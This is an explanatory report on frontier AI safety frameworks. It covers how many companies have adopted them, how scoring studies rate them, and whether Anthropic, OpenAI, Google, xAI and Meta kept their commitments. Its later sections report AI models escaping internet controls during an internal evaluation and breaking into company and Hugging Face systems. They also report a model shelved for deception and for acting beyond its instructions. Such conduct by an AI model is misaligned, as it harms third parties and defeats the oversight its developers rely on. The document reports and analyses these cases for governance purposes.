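# Does wider adoption of frontier safety frameworks show real progress in AI risk management?

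## What is a frontier safety framework, and how many AI companies have one?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if a test shows danger. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or run cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or speed up AI research until people can no longer control it. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses the name Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

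At least twelve companies had a framework by the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Whether that growth is progress depends partly on what a framework does and what people count as one.

### How a framework works

A framework is built around if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before going further. X is a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. Committing early is meant to keep a company from having to choose safeguards when it already has a dangerous model and a planned launch date.

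OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because it lists its thresholds and their consequences together in one table. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three categories of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability qualifies for tracking only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be new (nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

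OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the area. "Counterfactual" means compared with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model that only repeats what someone could have looked up with those tools does not reach the threshold.

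A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable in danger to the pathogens that US health authorities rank as most dangerous. It is also Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human help.

If a model is rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model to outsiders. It must also have security controls during development, since a thief who copied the model would get around every safeguard on the public product. If a model is rated Critical, safeguards must also reduce the risk during development, even if OpenAI never plans a release. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards at that level would look like, so the instruction in the table is to "halt further development" until it has specified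 them.

An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. This process leaves a lot of room for judgment. OpenAI does not define "meaningful" assistance numerically, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached the threshold.

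Version 2 still appears to have been in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI gave its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, to a model called Astra. The Critical threshold in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has almost the same wording as in April 2025, and OpenAI linked the framework's name to the April 2025 update. OpenAI had told reporters on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

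In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### From one policy to a public promise

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first such policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI dates its first version to December 2023 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Governments quickly adopted the idea. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the same approach under the name "responsible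 capability scaling", in which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and are prepared to pause if the safeguards are not ready.

Frontier safety frameworks went from being a few companies' policies to something like an industry norm at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later, for a total of twenty. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

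The signatories also promised that each framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. If no safeguards could do that, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. This last promise is demanding because it covers developing a model as well as deploying it, and it has no exception for a company whose competitors are going ahead.

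### Twelve companies, counted several ways

The most widely used figure comes from an international panel's review of the evidence. In the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the number of companies with frameworks had "more than doubled" that year, to at least twelve. But they judged that the overall effectiveness of frameworks and new technical safeguards "remains uncertain", which they attributed to a lack of shared ways to measure how well safeguards perform in practice. They also reported significant disagreement about whether current approaches are sufficient.

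The number is accurate, but the dates also matter. The table shows where all twenty Seoul signatories stood at the end of 2025.

| Position at the end of 2025 | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before 2025 | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver (all 2024) | 5 |
| Published one in early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | 6 |
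| Had a draft in February 2025 and a full version in August | xAI | 1 |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

The number of companies with a frontier safety framework more than doubled in 2025, from five to twelve, but the growth all came early in the year, around the Paris deadline. METR counted twelve companies in the March 2025 edition of its survey and twelve again in December. Between those editions, xAI replaced its draft with a full version, and no new companies joined the list.

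The timing is decent evidence that the Seoul commitment worked for some companies. Its public deadline seems to have led several large firms to write their first frameworks. The timing is also evidence that this effect ended when the deadline passed. Some signatories could meet the deadline with a document they already had. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its summit commitments shortly before the Paris summit, it pointed to the framework it had published in December 2023, five months before the Seoul commitments were signed.

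Based on the dates in the table, at most eleven of the twenty signatories had a finished framework by the deadline, when the Paris summit opened.

Publications word the count differently. Bengio and colleagues wrote in one place that companies had "published or announced" frameworks, which is looser than saying they had published them. The full International AI Safety Report of 2026 says twelve companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025. That figure includes companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that revised older policies, so it does not by itself measure growth. It may also be slightly too high. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no revision for Magic or Naver, which both published in 2024, and excluding them would reduce the count to ten.

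In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the same twelve companies as having published their frameworks "following" the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before it. The slip is small, but it gives the summit credit for those two policies.

The count also depends on which documents qualify as frontier safety frameworks. METR lists twelve, but found capability thresholds in all except those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Without a threshold, a framework can't make an if-then commitment, at least in the form of OpenAI's example. Cohere's framework is the furthest from the original idea. The dangers it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegally discriminatory outputs. These are real harms that a company selling to businesses has good reason to manage, but they differ from the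 mass-casualty risks that METR had in mind in 2023. On a strict definition, the count at the end of 2025 is closer to nine than to twelve.

Of the twenty companies, twelve have frameworks and six do not. The other two are IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, but METR did not accept this summary as a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on the device itself, such as a phone, and METR mentions it separately without adding it to the twelve. A more generous count could include Samsung, making thirteen. METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents.

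### Who is missing

The total of twelve also doesn't show how much of the frontier those companies cover, because Magic and G42 count the same as OpenAI. For managing severe risks, whether the developers of the strongest models have frameworks matters more than how many frameworks exist.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, comes closer to answering that question in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Its staff picked nine leading developers based on their standing on a public leaderboard that April and their continuing investment in frontier models, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Five of the nine had a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had none.

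This is consistent with METR's count of twelve, because the other seven companies on METR's list were outside the institute's sample. All five had been on METR's list since 2025, and none of the other four companies in the sample had joined them by June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The text of existing policies did change in that time. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's policy as going from version 2.2 in May 2025 to version 3.4, with four versions between February and May 2026.

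Of the four companies without a framework, Mistral and Z.ai had promised one by signing the Seoul commitments, and by mid-2026 they were more than a year late. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to define measurable tiers of risk. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so they have not broken a promise of this kind.

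Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Unlike xAI, the company also answered the institute's long survey of safety practices, but it had still not published a framework.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. Eighteen months later, neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had published a framework of the kind the Seoul signatories promised. The institute's reviewers gave some credit to companies without frameworks for signing relevant safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

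These companies do have rules to follow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited China's binding requirements on content labelling and incident reporting, along with its voluntary national standards for AI risk management, with giving Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some measures. But the binding rules mostly address problems other than catastrophic risks. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, a company must remove unlawful content, adjust its model where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. This duty has government backing, which most frameworks lack. However, as the institute pointed out in 2026, the reporting system has no direct connection to catastrophic risks, so it doesn't establish what DeepSeek or Alibaba would do if a test showed that a new model could help a novice make a biological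 weapon.

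## How much do the published frameworks commit companies to?

A framework changes what a company does only if it commits the company to something the company might otherwise avoid. Since October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first framework, people have argued over whether these documents can do that.

### Pauses done right or risk management done wrong

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Campaigners were then calling for a pause in AI development, and Hubinger thought they were vague about what would end it. Someone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have a condition for resuming in mind, and a framework can state that condition in writing.

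He expected companies to accept this more easily than an immediate halt, because they would be giving up possible future revenue rather than existing revenue. Governments could then turn the voluntary rules into law. In his view, governments deal well with an industry in which 80% of companies have accepted a safety standard and the other 20% are going ahead without it.

Hubinger acknowledged a gap in the plan. He thought careful engineers could already test whether a model *could* do something dangerous if it tried, but nobody knew how to test reliably whether it *would* try. He wanted frameworks to include an explicit placeholder for the second kind of test. He also wanted companies to fine-tune models (train them further) to bring out what they can do, and to show that their tests were sound, for instance by using an outside auditor.

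Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) that risk management in nuclear power starts from how much risk is acceptable. The US regulator requires reactor designs to have a theoretical rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic instead started from a list of dangerous abilities, and called it "unlikely" that a model at its third safety level could survive by itself in the real world. Campos asked whether that meant one chance in 10 or one in 1,000. Without a number, if such a model did survive, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had bad luck.

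Campos also objected to competitor clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards if rivals do not apply similar ones. He called this the "white knight clause", because every developer thinks of itself as the good company that should stay ahead.

Some of Campos's evidence was weak. He estimated the yearly chance of extinction from a model at Anthropic's third level, between 1% and 5%, by asking forecasters and researchers around him. He also conceded that specialists in other industries consider ISO 31000, the general standard he used for comparison, extremely weak. His worry about competitor clauses has since gained support, because by the end of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had one in some form.

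Hubinger replied that he agreed the existing policies were insufficient. He thought he and Campos disagreed about whether a weak policy now makes a strong law easier to pass later. Campos expected too little time for revisions. Events since then partly support both of them. California and the European Union have written frameworks into their rules, which was the second step in Hubinger's plan. But only 60% of the Seoul signatories had a framework of any quality by the end of 2025. A reader who reviewed *RSPs are pauses done right* at the start of that year saw no likely path to 80% of companies having a reasonable one. The same reader thought the title was wrong about voluntary policies but could be roughly right about policies enforced by international regulation.

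The commitment to pause has weakened the most. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies and later joined Anthropic, has said that pausing regardless of what rivals do "was never the intent", according to an interview quoted in a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*. His statement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 policy, and Hubinger had clearly understood the idea differently.

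### Acting before the evidence is complete

Karnofsky's own case for frameworks, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), depends less on pausing. He detailed one if-then commitment, triggered when a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The company may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can do neither, it should not even store the model.

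People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can all sign this commitment. Those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little beyond testing, while those who think it is close expect real safeguards soon. The commitment also gives a company's security team a target to plan for.

It is hard to know when a model has reached the trigger. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to build a weapon with and without the model, but nobody can run that experiment. Companies mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails those is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. So the method works best while models are weak, and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra suggests that this period is ending.

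*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises a related objection. Someone writing triggers in 2020 might have chosen signs of deception, or an escape from containment in a toy experiment, and models have since met or nearly met such triggers. A company can always set its next trigger slightly beyond what its current model does. But a company that had bound itself to those triggers in 2020 would have stopped over warning signs that passed without catastrophe.

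Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities. He recommended an escape clause for early frameworks, so that a careful developer would not have to let a careless one take the lead. Campos said this clause kills commitments. It may well be sensible for the company, but it makes the promise depend on what rivals do, so outsiders can't rely on it as they could on an unconditional one.

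Early frameworks were weak, but Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that releasing them early and improving them over time may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. Campos had already asked for evidence that any industry had raised its ambitions this way within five years. Three years on, the frameworks themselves provide some evidence.

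### What the twelve documents contain

In December 2025, METR looked for nine elements in each of twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often the company will run tests, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests.

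Nine companies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six set both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, xAI and Naver set conditions for holding back a release but not for stopping development. Magic and Nvidia do the reverse, and Cohere sets neither. The Seoul commitments called for both, so half of the twelve frameworks omit at least part of the most demanding promise their companies signed.

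Seven companies promise thorough testing, while Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia do not. The other commitments depend on this testing, because testers who underestimate a model's capabilities can miss that it has reached the threshold at which the company must act. Hubinger put this kind of testing first on his list of what a good policy needs.

### Scores out of 100

METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a firm promise and a vague one got the same credit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also tried to measure how strong the commitments were. They work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, and include Campos. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Each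 criterion gets a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, with "we may" scoring lower than "we will".

The median score is 18%. The table sets the scores beside the elements that METR did not find.

| Company | Elements missing in METR's comparison | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | 34% |
| OpenAI | None | 33% |
| G42 | None | 24% |
| Meta | None | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | None | 20% |
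| Microsoft | None | 18% |
| Amazon | Halting development | 18% |
| xAI | Halting development, full elicitation, test timing | 16% |
| Nvidia | Thresholds, halting deployment, full elicitation, test timing | 16% |
| Magic | Halting deployment, full elicitation | 11% |
| Naver | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, full elicitation | 10% |
| Cohere | Thresholds, both halting conditions, full elicitation, test timing | 8% |

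The two organisations used different methods and broadly agree on how the companies rank. The six companies with every element are also at the top of SaferAI's ranking, though Amazon ties with Microsoft. But none of the six earned more than about a third of the marks.

A low score could mean that nobody yet knows how to do better. To test this, Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing text on every criterion. Here is how it works for two companies and three of the governance criteria, with equal weights for simplicity:

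| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Committee that advises on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Outside review | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Average | 53% | 47% | 80% |

A framework that combined the two companies' commitments would reach 80%, but neither company comes close to that on its own. Combining the strongest commitments from all twelve companies would give 54% across the 65 criteria, three times the median score. Much of the shortfall therefore looks like a choice, because companies could close that part by adopting commitments their peers have already published.

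How much of the shortfall is due to companies' choices varies by subject. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. AI companies could set up risk committees and appoint auditors, as banks and nuclear operators have done for decades. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, which suggests that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

The ceiling probably makes the industry look slightly better than it is. Taking the highest of twelve marks favours marks that were too generous. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text also came from companies outside the five leading developers. These companies may find strict promises easier to make because their models are less likely to trigger them.

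Some of the gaps bear directly on the 2023 argument. Nine companies scored zero on looking for risks nobody has thought of yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI's first framework had a workstream for this, so the idea was already available. Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company says it will accept. xAI came fairly close to stating one for misuse by naming more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but like every other company it gave no probability, which Campos had asked for in 2023.

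The third gap is in auditing. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. Outside review is more common, and G42 promises it every year. Anthropic promised it roughly every year, but only to check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish findings without interference, so by that standard none had committed to a fully independent audit.

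### How far to trust the scores

The criteria may be too demanding for AI companies because they come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which developed their methods over decades, often after accidents. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say low scores may be natural in a young field. Cohere makes a similar argument in its framework, which leaves out risks from autonomous AI because the company considers the research on them immature.

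The three frameworks without capability thresholds fall short even of the industry's own, less demanding description of a framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published that description in 2024. As Stelling and colleagues summarise it, a framework typically covers how the company identifies and assesses risks, its thresholds, its safeguards, when it would pause, and who is responsible. The Forum has also defended flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

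SaferAI also scored what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company with good private practices but a thin document scores lower than one that promises a lot and does little. Press coverage can obscure this distinction. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, on 65 criteria, as a finding about practices. The criteria don't measure whether a promise is adequate either, so a company can earn marks for a clear threshold that it has set too high to catch a dangerous model.

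In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a GovAI rubric for grading frameworks from A to F on seven broad criteria, such as robustness. But they did not grade any frameworks with it, and because the criteria are broad, graders would have to decide for themselves what a robust framework contains. Stelling and colleagues wrote 65 narrow criteria to avoid that problem, but they still had to use judgment. They gave xAI 50%, the joint-highest score, for its policy on putting development on hold, whereas METR found that xAI had set no conditions for halting development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

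SaferAI has interests here too. It helped write G42's framework, which came third. Campos led the work that produced the benchmark, so the study partly measures companies against the view he took in 2023. The study discloses the G42 connection and gives a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 marks, so anyone can check them. The broad finding would hold without G42, but small differences in rank are less reliable, and Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

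### Meta and models that cannot be recalled

Scoring frameworks on their text can miss a lot, as Meta's fourth place shows. Meta has released models with open weights, which anyone can download, copy and alter. Most of the safeguards in these frameworks assume that the company keeps control of the model. Karnofsky cites two papers that report removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, one of which describes the process as cheap. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model it hosts can quickly restrict access, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

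Meta's framework earned some of its best marks for its post-release commitments. Meta says it will monitor how its models behave in use and revise its risk assessments, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for incorporating newly discovered risks into those assessments. But once a model's weights are open, Meta can apply what it learns only to later models. The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends on testing before release, where the framework's commitments are weaker. SaferAI reads the framework as committing Meta to stress-test its safeguards only for models it is not considering for external release.

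In the wording METR quoted in December 2025, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta judges this by whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model would not reach the threshold if a rival's model already enabled the same scenario. An open release makes this problem worse because it permanently raises the level of help available to everyone, leaving each later model with less to add. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that the frameworks of Meta and four other leading developers still "have weak teeth".

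Companies may still have good reason to release open weights. Karnofsky saw a case for ruling it out once a model can help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction, but he left the question open because open models also bring large benefits. A risk might justify tighter security around a private model but not the loss of a public one. To make that judgment in advance, a company would have to say how much risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on that criterion, at 22%.

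## Have companies done what their frameworks say?

The best evidence that frameworks change what companies do is that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help someone make biological weapons.

Anthropic was the first to take precautions, in May, with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required it to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, and Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. In June, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In July, it treated its new ChatGPT agent as having reached that threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that the model would help a novice. Google DeepMind took similar precautions in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

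Once a company had put a model in the higher category, its framework called for the safeguards. But the companies classified their own models, and all three chose caution when the evidence was unclear. A company that wanted to avoid the expense could have cited the same evidence to justify going ahead without the safeguards.

All three still released their models. A harder test of a framework is whether a company follows it when that means losing time or giving up a product, and OpenAI faced that test in 2026.

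### Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' follow-up, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

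OpenAI then went further and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When that was published on 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

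It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework's instruction to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused many Astra workloads in August but let others continue under the new controls. Whether this satisfied the instruction depends on when Astra counted as Critical and when the safeguards counted as specified, both of which OpenAI decided. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

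The two-week pause also had a cause the framework did not provide for. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Astra was not involved. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High, so the framework's strictest development rules did not apply to it. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model also played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated it.

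On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

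The Preparedness Framework probably did not require this decision, because its thresholds are for dangerous abilities, and a tendency to deceive is not one of them. In August, OpenAI had said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", including stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On the day it confirmed the shelving, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

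OpenAI publicly described the wider process seven weeks later in *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence is insufficient.

The older framework could have applied in one way. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a Critical model, it said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". If GPT-6.1 Astra was also Critical, its poor alignment might have left it without a safeguard the framework required. But Jain's explanation, as Ray reports it, concerned the model's behaviour and not a threshold.

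The shelving is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release over safety, but weaker evidence that it would do so because of its framework. This matters to anyone relying on the framework, because a company can more easily drop a standard it never wrote down.

### Three disputed cases

Google's dispute was about documentation. In 2023 it promised the White House it would publish reports, including safety evaluations, for significant new public models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card and published one about three weeks later. Google replied that it considered the March release experimental and had already tested the model for safety.

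That reply is only partly convincing. The public could use the model, whatever Google called the release, and had no report to check during those weeks. But a late model card does not show that Google skipped any tests, and the promise at issue was separate from its Frontier Safety Framework.

xAI's lateness is easier to establish because its promises had dates. It had only a draft ready by the Seoul deadline of February 2025. The draft promised a revised version within three months, but xAI took six. In July, while the framework was still unfinished, it released Grok 4 without a model card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card in August, at the same time as the full framework.

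A year after xAI finished its framework, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at the company connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. This made the thresholds "effectively non-binding", so xAI could hardly violate the framework.

The most serious dispute is over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach High for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group also alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53, which now requires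 large developers to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

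Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the new model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

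The point about timing is stronger. OpenAI may well have meant the narrower rule all along, but it published that reading together with the model that needed it. The evidence on autonomy is thin on both sides. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test and relies on proxies, and a benchmark result for an older model doesn't settle the matter.

When Nolan asked about the complaint that month, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI's practice has since moved towards what the Midas Project wanted. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it applied misalignment monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools.

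### What the systematic assessments found

Individual cases can mislead because people notice the companies that publish the most and the releases that go wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* compares nine companies on the same 37 indicators. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers used public documents and survey answers to grade each company from A to F in six areas. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

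The grades for safety frameworks mostly cover what companies have written down, while the grades for risk assessment cover the tests they have carried out.

| Company | Has a framework? | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
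| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F |

All four companies without a framework failed on risk assessment, and all five with one did at least slightly better. This fits the view that frameworks go along with real testing, but it does not show that they cause it. The top-scoring companies are also among the richest and might have tested their models without a framework.

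xAI is the warning against counting documents. It has a framework, yet it scored lower overall than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which do not. The institute credits those two companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no data from xAI on whether its models can speed up AI research, one of the main dangers that frameworks are supposed to track.

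Even for the leading companies, outsiders must largely rely on what the companies say about their own testing. The institute found almost no independent review of companies' safety tests, and little outside testing before companies began using models internally. It praised OpenAI for strong external testing but also told the company to assess the risks of internal use before broad internal deployment "rather than after". The advice came out in July, the same month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

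The scores warrant some caution. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and it chose the companies and the indicators. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group whose general counsel criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful, but the gap of about two points between Anthropic and xAI is too large for one reviewer to explain. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June, before the Astra pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI's score reflects neither.

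An academic study found a similar spread in how well companies kept older promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. That zero therefore does not mean that eleven companies leave their models unguarded. The *AI Safety Index* has a milder version of the same problem, because four of its nine companies did not answer the survey.

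Zach Stein-Perlman, who graded AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2025 that the companies' published test reports mostly fail to support their claims. Companies often reported that their models did well on dangerous tasks, especially in biology and cybersecurity, without explaining why they still considered those models safe.

### Why outsiders often cannot tell

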